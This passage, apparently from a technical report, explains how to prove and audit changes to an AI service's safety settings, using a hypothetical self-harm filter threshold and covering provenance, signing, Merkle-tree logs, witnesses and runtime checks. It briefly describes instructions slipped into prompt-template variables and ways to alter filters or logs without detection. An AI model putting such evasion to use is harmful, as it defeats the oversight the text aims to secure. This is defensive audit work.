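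### A bundle for the threshold change

Suppose the company keeps its settings in three files: the system prompt template, the filter thresholds and a list of moderation rules. Packing them into one bundle ensures they change together, which matters if someone wrote a rule with a particular threshold in mind.

The packing script first has to put the files in a fixed form. A program reads 0.9 and 0.90 as the same number, but they give the file different hashes. Reordering the thresholds also changes the hash. ZIP archives store the time of each file's last change, so packing the same text twice can produce two different bundles. The company could avoid these problems by sorting the thresholds by name, always writing two decimal places and leaving out the times. But it should leave the prompt's text unchanged, because even an extra line break might affect how the model responds.

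The script then hashes each file and writes a list, called a manifest:

```
prompt.txt         71c0...
rules.txt          e4d9...
thresholds.json    2a8b...
```

The hash of this list, say b3f6..., identifies the whole bundle. If only the threshold changes, the third line changes and so does the bundle's hash. The first two lines stay the same, so an auditor can see that the prompt and the rules did not change. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends the same design for AI models, partly because it lets people check just the files they need. An auditor could check the thresholds without seeing the prompt.

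The provenance for A's bundle might contain the following, with invented and shortened hashes:

```
subject:                safety-bundle, b3f6...
predicate type:         build provenance, version 1
build type:             pack safety settings, version 1
external parameters:    repository safety-config, branch main
resolved dependencies:  safety-config, commit c47a...
builder:                company build platform
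started:                7 September 2026, 09:46:05 UTC
finished:               7 September 2026, 09:46:07 UTC
```

A real statement would be in JSON, a text format for data, and the platform would sign it in a DSSE envelope. An auditor who finds bundle b3f6... on a server can use this record to find A's commit, and from there B's approval. The provenance doesn't include the threshold, so the auditor has to open the bundle to see that it is 0.90.

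### What "building" means for plain text

SLSA defines a build broadly enough to include prompts and thresholds, even though they don't need to be compiled into a program. The process may leave the contents unchanged, and even a ZIP file of unchanged source counts as a built package. If a service loads its settings straight from the repository by a commit's full identifier, build provenance is unnecessary under SLSA because the identifier already fixes the contents.

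A separate record becomes useful once software changes the files between review and loading. For example, a script might insert a shared paragraph about self-harm into 20 prompts, or convert the thresholds into another format. The service then loads different files from the ones reviewers saw.

An auditor with access to the repository can check the link between the commit and the bundle without trusting the company's build platform. The auditor runs the packing script on commit c47a... and sees whether the result has the hash b3f6... This requires a reproducible build, which can be hard to achieve for large programs but should be easy for three text files. For a text bundle, making the build reproducible may be a better use of effort than hardening the platform to reach Level 3, although the company would still want signed provenance for automatic checks.

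Passing the threshold to the script as an external parameter would defeat the purpose even at Level 3, because the repository could contain 0.70 while the bundle contains 0.90. The provenance would include the parameter, but somebody would have to check it separately. SLSA recommends keeping such values in the source files.

It would be worse if the script fetched the threshold from a database during the build. Level 3 allows a build to contact outside systems and requires only a best effort to list everything the build fetched. The provenance could therefore be valid without showing where 0.90 came from. The company should block network access while the script runs, a requirement SLSA is considering for a possible Level 4.

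An engineer's own computer is another weak point, because some tools read a settings file there, work out the final values and send only those to the server. The server then can't verify that the values came from the repository. SLSA's preferred solution is for the build platform to read the repository itself.

### Settings edited in a live console

If an administrator changes a threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 in a web console, there is no build for provenance to describe. The console replaces one number in a database, without using a source file or producing a bundle.

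The company could export the console's settings every night and pack the export into a bundle. The provenance would accurately describe the packing, but it would only link the bundle to the settings the export script read that night. It wouldn't identify who made a change, and it would miss any change that somebody made and reversed between exports.

A better arrangement would have the console propose a commit instead of writing to the database. The administrator could keep using familiar menus, and the change would go through review and packing like any other. This would take longer, which could matter in an emergency. Alternatively, the console could sign an in-toto statement for each edit, with the old and new values, the account and the time. The company would probably have to design the predicate itself, and SLSA's Build levels wouldn't apply because the statement would record an edit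 rather than a build.

### Refusing to deploy an unproven bundle

Provenance is useless if nobody checks it, so the software that deploys the settings should check every bundle automatically. Following SLSA's steps, it would verify the signature, compare the hash in the statement with the bundle's real hash, and confirm that the build platform is trusted. It would then compare the repository, build type and external parameters with their expected values, and reject the bundle if there were any unrecognised parameters. A's file with 0.95 would fail because no provenance contains its hash.

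Google has run such a check on its own services for years. Google (2019) announced that it verified both code and configuration before deployment. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the check works. Borg runs Google's services on its many machines. When someone asks Borg to start a program, its central controller first checks the request against that service's policy. If the request fails, the program doesn't start, even if the person normally has permission to deploy it.

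By default, the policy covers any configuration that engineers supply at deployment. Changes to command-line settings must go through the same review as code, so a threshold set on the command line would need a second person's approval. Changes to the policy also require review. At least once a day, another process checks for running programs that no longer comply and notifies their owners.

Google lets engineers bypass the check in an emergency. The engineer has to give a reason, which the system logs with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system then notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. An AI company could do the same for urgent changes to a filter, so that an auditor would at least have a list of each time someone skipped the check.

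Services without access to sensitive data can also have a looser policy or none, and Google uses different controls for some machine-learning code that engineers revise too often for review before each deployment. Google designed the system to protect user data, and its description doesn't cover AI filters. The system is a precedent for checking configuration, but its description isn't evidence of how Google handles the safety settings of its Gemini models.

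Lees and Chuvakin (2025) presented the system in November of that year as current practice at Google. Smaller companies can do something similar. Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ closing the supply chain gap in Kubernetes* describes a plugin that checks signatures and attestations before Kubernetes runs a software package.

This kind of check would leave two gaps. First, a service can pass it at 10:00 and fetch a new threshold from a feature-flag service at 10:05, so the service would have to check every bundle it loads while running. Second, old bundles keep their valid provenance, so rolling back to March's looser prompt would pass this check just as it passes a signature check. To catch such a rollback, the company also needs a signed record of which bundle should be live now.

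### Harmful changes with valid provenance

The bundle's provenance is still correct even if raising the threshold to 0.90 lets harmful replies through, because it attests only that the platform packed the approved files from the right commit. The provenance for Wednesday's return to 0.70 would be equally good.

Someone could also change the thresholds through the packing script, for example by adding a line that raises each one by 0.05 during packing. The build platform would run the script and sign the result, even at Level 3. The threshold file in the repository would still contain 0.90, so a reviewer who read only that file would miss the change. Reviewers therefore need to treat the script as part of the safety configuration.

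If xAI's servers had run a deployment check that rejected any Grok prompt without valid provenance, the person behind the May 2025 change would have had to go through the repository or disable the check. The July update, which xAI didn't call unauthorised, would probably have passed.

Provenance could still have helped xAI's engineers find the cause in July. SLSA lets a build record the hash of its fully evaluated configuration as a by-product. If xAI had also kept the configuration itself, the engineers could have compared the text from two builds. This would have worked only if the build assembled the prompt, because the record would have missed any lines that upstream code added as each message arrived.

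### Model signing

Work on provenance for AI has concentrated on models and their training data. In April, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a tool for signing models, in partnership with NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format followed in June. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how one signature covers a list of files and their hashes. Its examples are weights, configuration files, datasets and tokenizers, which split text into units a model can process.

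Prompts and filters aren't among the examples. But the format identifies files by hash, whatever they contain, so it could probably cover the three-file bundle with little or no change. The Coalition for Secure AI also expects the approach to extend to datasets and agents once the software is ready.

An OMS signature on the bundle would show that the company had signed these exact files, but unlike build provenance, it would not link them to A's commit or to a build. When the coalition approved its paper in September 2025, support for signed provenance was only planned.

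According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets, has also integrated the format. Both serve people who download models and can check the files themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot on a website never receives the files, so we can't infer much about hosted services from these adoptions.

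Filters may get so little attention partly because the coalition works on security and explicitly excludes content safety, including hateful or abusive output. A security engineer would see a moderation threshold as someone else's responsibility, even though an attacker who can change it may do as much harm as one who alters the model.

### AI bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists a product's components. The US government formalised the idea in 2018, according to *TAIBOM* (2025), and several groups have since adapted it for AI. SLSA compares this list to the ingredients label on food, and its own rules to the hygiene standards that make the label believable.

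In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI inventory, agreed by the member countries' cybersecurity agencies. The list includes hashes for models and datasets, but has no element for a system prompt or a threshold. It mentions input and output filters only as an example of a security control. A company could follow the guidance completely and describe its self-harm filter only as "input/output filters". Raising the filter's threshold to 0.90 wouldn't alter that entry, although it might change the system's version number and date.

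OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, first published in March 2026, goes a little further by including prompt templates among the components to describe in CycloneDX, a widely used inventory format. The term could cover a system prompt, but in a folder of model files it often means only the layout that separates the user's words from the model's. The guide mentions safety guardrails only as something to document, alongside the model's intended use and known limitations, and a written description of a guardrail wouldn't reveal a changed threshold.

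Prediction Guard, a vendor whose product exports CycloneDX inventories, comes closer to covering safety configuration. It argues that an inventory should include system instructions and guardrails, including toxicity classifiers, because each has its own version and risks. The CycloneDX project plans to have version 2.0 record what an AI agent may do, where it needs a person's approval, and what the delivered system actually does.

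Companies may struggle to find software that produces any of these inventories. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) report in *AIGen* that few automated tools comply with SPDX 3.0, a rival format. Their own generator accepts plugins, so a company could write one to collect prompts and thresholds. The resulting inventory would list what the company had at one moment. To find out how a threshold changed from 0.70 to 0.90, an auditor would need two such inventories and the provenance behind the second.

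### The Atlas framework

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), the most ambitious of these projects, sets out to record every step in a model's life, from data preparation to deployment. It hashes each step's inputs and outputs and signs a record of the step that includes the previous record's hash, so an auditor can follow the chain backwards. The work runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which software it is running.

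The researchers tested a prototype by fine-tuning two language models, BERT and a BGE reranker (a model that sorts search results). The records added less than 8% to the training work. They call their performance tests preliminary.

Atlas tracks components such as datasets, training software, weights and training settings, but not system prompts or filters, though its design could suit them. Unlike SLSA, Atlas treats the organisation that makes the model as a possible attacker, which is the assumption an outside auditor of an AI company needs. It relies on a trustworthy log and trustworthy checkers, so the company shouldn't run those itself. Spoczynski and colleagues found that support for protected computing on graphics chips was still a problem for training. A text bundle wouldn't have this problem, since an ordinary processor can pack it in seconds.

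## How does a tamper-evident log expose later edits?

Engineer A's commit, B's approval and the bundle's provenance are separate signed records, and a company that holds all the keys could replace them after an incident. A tamper-evident log makes this much riskier by linking each entry to the ones before it. An outsider who recorded a single hash of the log on Monday can then detect any later edit to what it contained that day.

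### Hash chains

The simplest such log is a hash chain. The software hashes each new entry together with the hash of the previous one:

h(n) = H( entry n, h(n−1) )

Each log entry stores its own hash, computed with a function such as SHA-256, and a copy of the previous entry's hash. Git's commits work in much the same way. Suppose a company's log holds eight changes to its safety settings, and entry 6 records a threshold change from 0.70 to 0.90. If an administrator edits entry 6 to read 0.75, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. If the administrator also updates that hash, the new hash doesn't match the copy in entry 7.

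*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) tests a small program of this kind that records the steps of AI-assisted work. Its check detected tampering in all 2,000 randomised trials, 500 each for editing an event, reordering two events, deleting one and inserting a forged one. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, compared with 0.24 without the hashes, and checking 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. A company that changes a few settings a day would not notice these delays.

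The trials show that the software works as its design implies, but they don't test a dishonest operator. Nakrani altered the stored events and left the later hashes alone, but an operator who controls the file can recompute them all. At the recording speed Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 events would take about four seconds, and the forged chain would pass verification. Nakrani acknowledges this gap and leaves the remedy, lodging the latest hash with an outside party, to future work. The trials also don't test for events that were never recorded, because the design assumes honest recording and each trial starts from a complete log.

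A hash chain also can't show that its end is missing. Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge this limit in *PerceptFence*, which describes a prototype that hides private material from AI assistants watching a user's screen. The prototype's log check detects edits and reordering among the entries that remain, but it accepts a shortened chain and even an empty one. If the company deleted entries 6, 7 and 8, the first five would still form a valid chain, and the threshold would appear to have stayed at 0.70. Nakrani's deletion trials presumably never removed only the last event, since no later event would have revealed the gap.

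An auditor who already holds h(8) can detect both a rebuilt chain and a shortened one. But to check entry 6 against h(8), the auditor also needs entries 7 and 8. In a log of a million entries, such a check could require reading hundreds of thousands of them.

### A Merkle tree over eight changes

Researchers solved this problem by arranging the hashes in a tree. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) traces the history back to Haber and Stornetta, who originated linked hashes to time-stamp documents. Schneier and Kelsey applied hashing to logs on machines that an attacker might take over, so that the attacker couldn't secretly alter entries made before the break-in. Crosby and Wallach then designed tree-shaped logs with short proofs.

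In a Merkle tree, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. For the eight changes it looks like this:

```
                      root
             /                    \
         h1-4                      h5-8
        /    \                    /    \
     h1-2    h3-4              h5-6    h7-8
     /  \    /  \              /  \    /  \
    h1  h2  h3  h4            h5  h6  h7  h8
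```

The auditor holds the root and wants to know whether the log really contains the threshold change. The company supplies entry 6 and three hashes: h5, h7-8 and h1-4. This is called an inclusion proof. The auditor then makes four calculations:

1. Hash entry 6 to get h6.
2. Hash h5 with h6 to get h5-6.
3. Hash h5-6 with h7-8 to get h5-8.
4. Hash h1-4 with h5-8 to get the root.

If the result equals the root the auditor holds, the log contains entry 6 exactly as shown. If the company had changed 0.90 to 0.75, the result would be different, and nobody knows a practical way to find three other hashes that would make it match the root. The auditor does not need to see the other seven entries.

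The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. For n entries, the proof therefore has log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A log with eight entries needs three hashes, and one with a million needs 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof for a million entries is 640 bytes.

A consistency proof answers a different question: has the company only added entries since the last visit, or has it also changed old ones? Suppose the auditor noted the root when the log had six entries. That old root was the hash of h1-4 and h5-6. The company now supplies h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8, and the auditor checks two equations:

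old root = H( h1-4, h5-6 )

new root = H( h1-4, H( h5-6, h7-8 ) )

If both equations hold, the first six entries are the same in both trees. An edit to entry 6 would change h5-6, so the same value could no longer satisfy both equations. The auditor can run this check without reading any entries, but it doesn't show whether the entries are true or whether others should have been added besides the two new ones.

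### Signed states, split views and witnesses

These proofs are only useful if the company can't later disown the root. The operator of a log therefore signs the tree's size and root from time to time, and engineers call the result a checkpoint:

```
log:         safety-log.example
size:        8
root:        93fe...
signature:   (made with the log's key)
```

The company could still sign two different checkpoints of size 8. Its own staff might see a tree in which entry 6 raises the threshold, while the auditor sees one in which entry 6 corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt. Both trees would have valid proofs, so the auditor couldn't detect this split view unless someone compared the two checkpoints. As *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* points out, anyone who finds two conflicting signed states can publish them as proof of misbehaviour.

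According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness signs a checkpoint only after a consistency proof has shown that the new tree extends the last one it signed. One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown. Detecting split views takes several, because the company might show each witness a different tree.

Suppose there are five witnesses, and readers accept a checkpoint only if at least three of them have signed it. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. More generally, if readers require N signatures from M witnesses, at least 2N − M witnesses must sign both checkpoints. If readers required four signatures out of five, the company would need three dishonest witnesses.

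Monitors are people or programs that look for entries that shouldn't be there, since witnesses don't read the entries. Engineer B could run a program that watches for approvals in B's name, and an auditor's program could flag every change that loosens a filter. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda compares a log without monitoring to a backup that nobody ever restores. The monitoring tool for Valsorda's example log at first let the operator hide recent entries by giving the monitor an old checkpoint. The fix was to check the time on the witnesses' signatures. The same check would reveal that the company had cut off entries 6 to 8 and was still handing out last week's checkpoint.

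Outside witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev counted 15 devices in the ArmoredWitness network. Trusted custodians look after them, but a single Google team, TrustFabric, operates the network. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed test witnesses run by the same team and described its production witnesses as in preparation. In June, IPng's *Certificate Transparency* listed IPng's production witness as "under construction". An AI company could start without these witnesses by asking its auditor, a university and a regulator to fill the role, since the work is light and doesn't require access to the entries.

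### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to log the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a mistake or break-in at an authority could give an impostor a certificate for someone else's site. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, where site owners can look for any they never requested.

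The original design of Certificate Transparency dates from June 2013. A log immediately returned a signed timestamp for each new certificate, promising to add the certificate to the tree within a set time, normally 24 hours. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports several incidents in which important logs missed this deadline. Let's Encrypt, the certificate authority where Aas works, now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. It kept its logs in large databases, and the yearly bill was approaching seven figures.

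The newer design, Static CT, adds the certificate to the tree before replying, so no promise is outstanding. It also publishes the tree as fixed files of 256 items each, which an ordinary web server can supply. Let's Encrypt planned to close its old logs on 28 February 2026, and its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now lists only the new kind as running. The Chrome browser used to require a timestamp from at least one log of the old design. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed on behalf of Chrome's team to drop this requirement because log operators had adopted the new design so quickly. Chrome's current policy does not include it.

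A log can also fail through an ordinary bug. In 2025, a software fault put incorrect data into two entries of a log that IPng ran. IPng couldn't correct the entries, because any change to them would have looked like tampering. It retired the log on 8 September and started a replacement. A company that logs its safety settings should expect mistakes and needs a way to add a correction that leaves the wrong entry in place.

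### Rekor

Rekor is the log of Sigstore, the signing project behind gitsign. It records signatures on software and other files. Anyone can use the public copy, so an AI company could record B's approval there without running its own log. The company would first have to decide what the entry may reveal, since some safeguards must stay confidential.

Rekor version 2, which Sigstore announced in *Rekor v2 GA* in October 2025, stores its tree in fixed files, as Static CT does. Sigstore replaces the log from time to time and puts the year in each new log's address. Users therefore need to save the inclusion proof they receive when they add an entry, along with the signature. Sigstore also promised to build witnesses into version 2 "soon" and expected most users to switch automatically.

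In mid-2026, Sigstore changed its plan and kept version 1 of its log as the default on the public service for the foreseeable future. Users can choose version 2, which runs beside it. Switching the default would break some users' software, and Sigstore expects the move to quantum-resistant signatures to do so again, so it would rather disrupt users only once. The delay seems sensible, but a company could wrongly assume it is on the newer log, so it should record which version issued its proofs.

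The software that checks the proofs can be the weak point. Cautious users may require proofs from several independent logs, in case an attacker takes over one of them. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in sigstore-go, a widely used Sigstore library. Before version 1.2.0, the library counted log entries instead of distinct logs, so one compromised log could meet a requirement for two or more.

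### When did the change happen?

A date that Engineer A types into a record is weak evidence of when the record was written, so the company can use a timestamp authority. The company sends the authority a hash, and the authority signs the hash together with the time on its own clock. This proves that the hashed data existed by that time, though it may be much older.

Timestamps on the log's root can show both the earliest and the latest time an entry could have been added. Suppose the authority signs the root at 09:45 on Monday, when the log has five entries, and again at 09:50, when it has six. With a consistency proof between the two roots, the auditor knows that the company added entry 6 during those five minutes. B could still have signed the approval in that entry a week earlier. To rule this out, the company could require every approval to include the log's latest root. If B's approval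 contains the root published at 09:35, B can't have signed it before then, because nobody could have predicted that hash.

In *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a 2026 thread that Valsorda started, John Schanck put the usual delay in Static CT logs at one minute. A log that fast would have settled whether xAI's "3:15 AM PST" meant 10:15 or 11:15 UTC, if xAI's systems had logged the change as it happened. But the timestamps only show when a change was logged. If an engineer raised the live threshold on Friday and logged it on Monday, the log would accurately show Monday, and an auditor relying on it would have the wrong day for the change.

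The time between published roots also matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) considers an attacker who takes over the machine that keeps the log. If the last root left the machine at 10:00 and the break-in happens at 10:20, the attacker can rewrite 20 minutes of entries without contradicting anything that outsiders hold. Publishing roots more often shrinks this window but can't close it. The paper's system publishes its roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, for $2.30 per 1,000 roots. At that price, an hourly root would cost about $20 a year.

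### Whom does the auditor have to trust?

The main difference between these records is who could alter an old entry without the auditor finding out.

| Record | Whom the auditor has to trust | What could still happen to entry 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audit log | Everyone who can edit the database | An administrator changes 0.90 to 0.75 |
| Write-once storage | The storage provider, and whoever set the rules for keeping data | The company shows the auditor a different store |
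| Timestamped roots | The timestamp authority | The company keeps two histories and has both timestamped |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | The entry is public, but nobody reads it |
| Roots on a public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | The company publishes the root but withholds the entry |

Some products don't fit exactly into any one of these rows. Amazon's CloudTrail, which records the commands that customers send to its cloud services, can supply signed digests of its log files. A customer's administrator then can't edit the files unnoticed, though the customer still has to trust Amazon. The log would probably include a change to a Bedrock guardrail made by such a command, but according to Seyedkazemi Ardebili, it doesn't include the text of a model's inputs and outputs.

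Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only a public blockchain works for parties who haven't agreed in advance on somebody to trust. That may be true of two companies in a sudden dispute, but an AI company and its auditor usually have time to agree on witnesses. When parties can agree, the researchers expect a transparency log or a timestamp authority to be cheaper and simpler. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for checks within a company. For safety settings, write-once storage would stop Engineer A from editing the log, but if the company itself is the suspect, someone outside it has to hold the latest root.

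### SCITT

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has generalised Certificate Transparency to cover other kinds of statement. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al., 2026) describes the result, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The IETF published the document in June 2026 as RFC 9943, which is on the standards track and has IETF consensus. A companion, RFC 9942, defines the format of the proofs.

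In SCITT, B would sign the approval and send it to a "transparency service". The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the approval to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature, and anyone with the service's public key can check it offline. The example receipt in the document comes from a tree of eight entries and has three hashes, like the proof for entry 6. B can register the same approval with several services and collect a receipt from each, or send only a hash if the text is too sensitive to share.

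The document focuses on software supply chains, but the services don't need to interpret the statements they log. Its examples of suitable statements include release approvals and deployment records, so an approval of a new threshold would fit easily. The rules for admission also have to go into the log. If the company ran its own service and stopped requiring B's signature in August, the auditor could see when the rule had changed.

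Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a signer can register a false statement, or register some statements and hold back others. Entries may also appear in a different order from the one in which people signed them. They advise rejecting any statement that comes without a receipt from a trusted service. This protects a reader who is handed an unlogged approval, but it doesn't help an auditor who never learns that a change took place.

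### VAP's claim to prove completeness

*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes to let auditors "prove that they have received all records, not just a selected subset". It would do this with Merkle proofs, numbered records and Merkle roots lodged with outside parties.

VAP has a much lower status than SCITT. It is an Internet-Draft by a single author, Kamimura, and the July 2026 version will expire on 22 January 2027 unless Kamimura updates it. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as "work in progress". Kamimura is still looking for an IETF group to take up VAP, and presents it as a way to start a discussion.

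The claim is right about records already in the log. If the company deletes entry 6, the numbers jump from 5 to 7 and the consistency proof fails. But if nobody ever logs the threshold change, the next change becomes entry 6, the numbers have no gap, and every proof passes. Numbering exposes such an omission only if something outside the company's control assigns a number to each change before anyone can decide to leave it out. VAP doesn't explain how to ensure that, so its proofs establish less than Kamimura claims.

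Kamimura cites Certificate Transparency as evidence that logs can address completeness. It comes close to completeness, but mostly because of a browser rule outside the logs. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires timestamps from at least two logs with different operators, or three logs if a certificate lasts more than 180 days. Chrome rejects a certificate without them. A certificate authority can still keep a certificate out of the logs, but most of the people it might deceive would see an error. According to DigiCert, Chrome has also told the authorities to log every website certificate by 15 June 2026.

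### Changes that nobody enters

A log can't reveal a change that nobody recorded in it, such as switching the self-harm filter to log-only mode for an hour. The hash chain stays intact, the Merkle proofs pass and the witnesses sign as usual. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness isn't a goal of their system.

A tamper-evident log can have large gaps even when everyone is honest. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric records what AI agents do and seals each record against tampering. In tests, it rejected all three kinds of tampering tried and recorded every expected call to a model or tool. But its records contained only about 65% of the kinds of evidence that ten test scenarios should have produced, because the software doesn't yet capture some kinds of event. Whoever holds the signing key can also seal a false record that no later check will detect.

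An AI company could follow Chrome's approach and program its service to reject any setting without a receipt. An engineer who wanted to raise the threshold would then have to log the change for it to take effect. However, an outage of the log would also block urgent fixes. Sigstore aims to keep the public Rekor log available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of outage a year. The company could use two logs and accept a receipt from either, or let engineers tighten a filter first and log the change afterwards.

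Unlogged changes could also leave traces elsewhere if other records showed which settings were in use. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for AI that helps coordinate medical care, ties every log entry to the policy versions in force at the time. If the self-harm filter recorded the hash of its settings with every decision, an unlogged hour in log-only mode would produce thousands of entries whose hash matched no approved change. To hide the change, the person responsible would also have to falsify those entries or stop the filter from writing them.

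Both measures rely on software that the company writes and runs. A dishonest company could remove the refusal rule, or have the filter report the hash of the approved settings while using different ones. The auditor would then need evidence from the running service itself.

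## Does the recorded configuration match what the service runs?

An honest company can keep a complete, witnessed log of approved changes and still run the wrong threshold. Its servers copy settings from place to place, hold them in memory and combine them with values from other systems. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the log won't show the resulting mismatch.

### How live settings drift

The approved history of the self-harm threshold is simple: 0.70, then a 10% trial of 0.90 from Monday at 10:00, then 0.90 for everyone from 16:00, and 0.70 again from Wednesday at 16:00. These are some of the ways in which the live service could depart from it:

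| Source of drift | What might happen to the threshold |
|---|---|
| Feature flag | The settings file has 0.70, but a forgotten flag keeps the filter in log-only mode for one group of customers |
| Staged release | The trial reaches 14% of traffic instead of 10% |
| Regional release | Servers in one region get the new value a day late |
| Stale cache | A server goes on using the 0.90 in its memory after Wednesday |
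| Emergency edit | An engineer sets 0.60 by hand, and the next release overwrites it |
| Failed rollback | The threshold returns to 0.70, but a moderation rule written for 0.90 stays live |

Requests can also reach servers whose settings are wrong for them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs in 2025 that made Claude's replies worse, and of routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. Engineer A's trial involved 10% of traffic for six hours, so a mistake in it could easily have gone unnoticed.

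The prompt a model receives can change even when every server has the right file. Suppose the company's template has a slot for service notices that is usually empty. If another program fills that slot with an instruction to answer every question in full, the model receives that instruction along with the approved ones, but the template and its hash stay the same.

Recombine demonstrated this in 2025 with xAI's published Grok template. Text placed in one of the template's variables changed the answer in every test run, while the template stayed the same. The experiment is good evidence that a template's hash can't establish what the model was told, though it is no evidence that anyone has misused a variable on xAI's servers. xAI has described a similar weakness, explaining that in July 2025 upstream code brought back old instructions that were missing from the public repository.

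When a company rents a model from another firm, that firm may add default system prompts of its own, usually without documenting them, according to *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026). The customer's repository would then be missing some of the instructions the model receives in conversations with the customer's users, and the customer might not know.

### Recording what each request used

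The most direct defence is for the service to make a small record each time it handles a message. For a message that scored 0.82 during Monday's trial, the record might look like this, with invented values and shortened hashes:

```
time:               7 September 2026, 11:04:32 UTC
server:             eu-17
rollout group:      new threshold
settings bundle:    b3f6...
prompt template:    71c0...
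variables:          date = 2026-09-07; notice = (empty)
rendered prompt:    0b9e...
self-harm filter:   score 0.82; threshold 0.90; mode = block
result:             passed
```

The rendered prompt includes the date, so its hash changes every day and the company can't compare it with a fixed list of approved hashes. A checking program can instead fill in the approved template with the recorded variables, hash the result and compare that hash with the rendered prompt's. If the two differ, something altered the text after the template was filled in. This check would have exposed lines that upstream code added to a finished prompt, but only if the service hashed the prompt immediately before sending it to the model.

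The check would still accept an instruction hidden inside a variable, because the program would rebuild the same bad text. The company therefore has to restrict what each variable may contain. A date variable should accept only a date, and a notice variable only approved notices. Free-text variables, such as a customer's description of its own business, are harder to restrict and deserve more attention from reviewers.

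The record must contain the threshold that the filter compared with the score. If the software reads the threshold from the settings file when it writes the record, a server that still has an old value of 0.90 in memory will record the file's 0.70. The recorded mode must also be the one the filter used. If the filter failed to run, the record should show the failure instead of an empty score.

### Comparing live settings with the approved ones

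A monitoring program can then compare these records with the approval statement. It should raise an alert at once for any value that nobody approved, such as 0.95. During the trial it also has to check the proportions, because 0.70 and 0.90 are both legitimate values on Monday afternoon. Out of 10,000 requests, about 1,000 should have used 0.90, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 940 and 1,060. If 1,400 requests used it, the trial was wider than the one B approved. (The range is larger if the company assigns whole customers to the trial, because some customers send far more messages than others.)

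After 16:00 on Wednesday, every record with a threshold of 0.90 is a mismatch. If one of 40 servers failed to reload its settings and handled 2.5% of the traffic, a graph of the average threshold would look almost normal, but a check of individual records would catch the fault at the first message that server handled.

The company should also regularly send each server a harmless test message that scores 0.82 and check that the filter blocks it. This would catch a server that records a threshold of 0.70 but applies 0.90.

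If an engineer tightens the filter by hand because harmful replies are getting through, a monitoring program that automatically corrects differences from the recorded configuration would loosen it again during the emergency. For safety settings, it seems better to alert someone other than the person who made the change and let them decide whether to keep it. An emergency edit that stays in place also needs its own log entry, or the next release will probably erase it.

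### When can an auditor rely on a recorded decision?

A power failure can erase a record even after a program has written it to a file, because the operating system often keeps the data in memory for a while before saving it to disk. The user may already have received the reply when the record is lost. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype built to address this problem.

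The prototype checks each request against a policy, gives the decision a sequence number, writes a record and returns a signed receipt. The operator chooses whether it waits for the record to be stored before returning the receipt. In "buffered" mode, it doesn't wait, and marks the receipt "durable=false". In the synchronised modes, it waits until the operating system reports that the data is safely stored, then returns a receipt marked "durable=true". If the write fails, the prototype stops instead of continuing with a gap in the sequence.

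Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer, with four worker threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes:

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check without a record | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signed receipt, durable=false | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed receipt, durable=true | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

A chatbot's user wouldn't notice a 16-millisecond wait. The limit of about 242 requests a second is a bigger problem, although it still allows nearly 21 million a day. Extra worker threads don't help, because the prototype keeps records in order by writing them one at a time. With eight threads, the median wait doubled to 32 milliseconds and the throughput stayed the same. A large service would need many copies of the program, each with its own sequence of records, and the auditor would need a list of those copies to check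 that no logs were missing.

The service would be faster if it waited for the disk only when someone changes a setting and buffered the records of ordinary messages. After a crash, the company might lose the records of the last few messages, but not the record of the threshold change.

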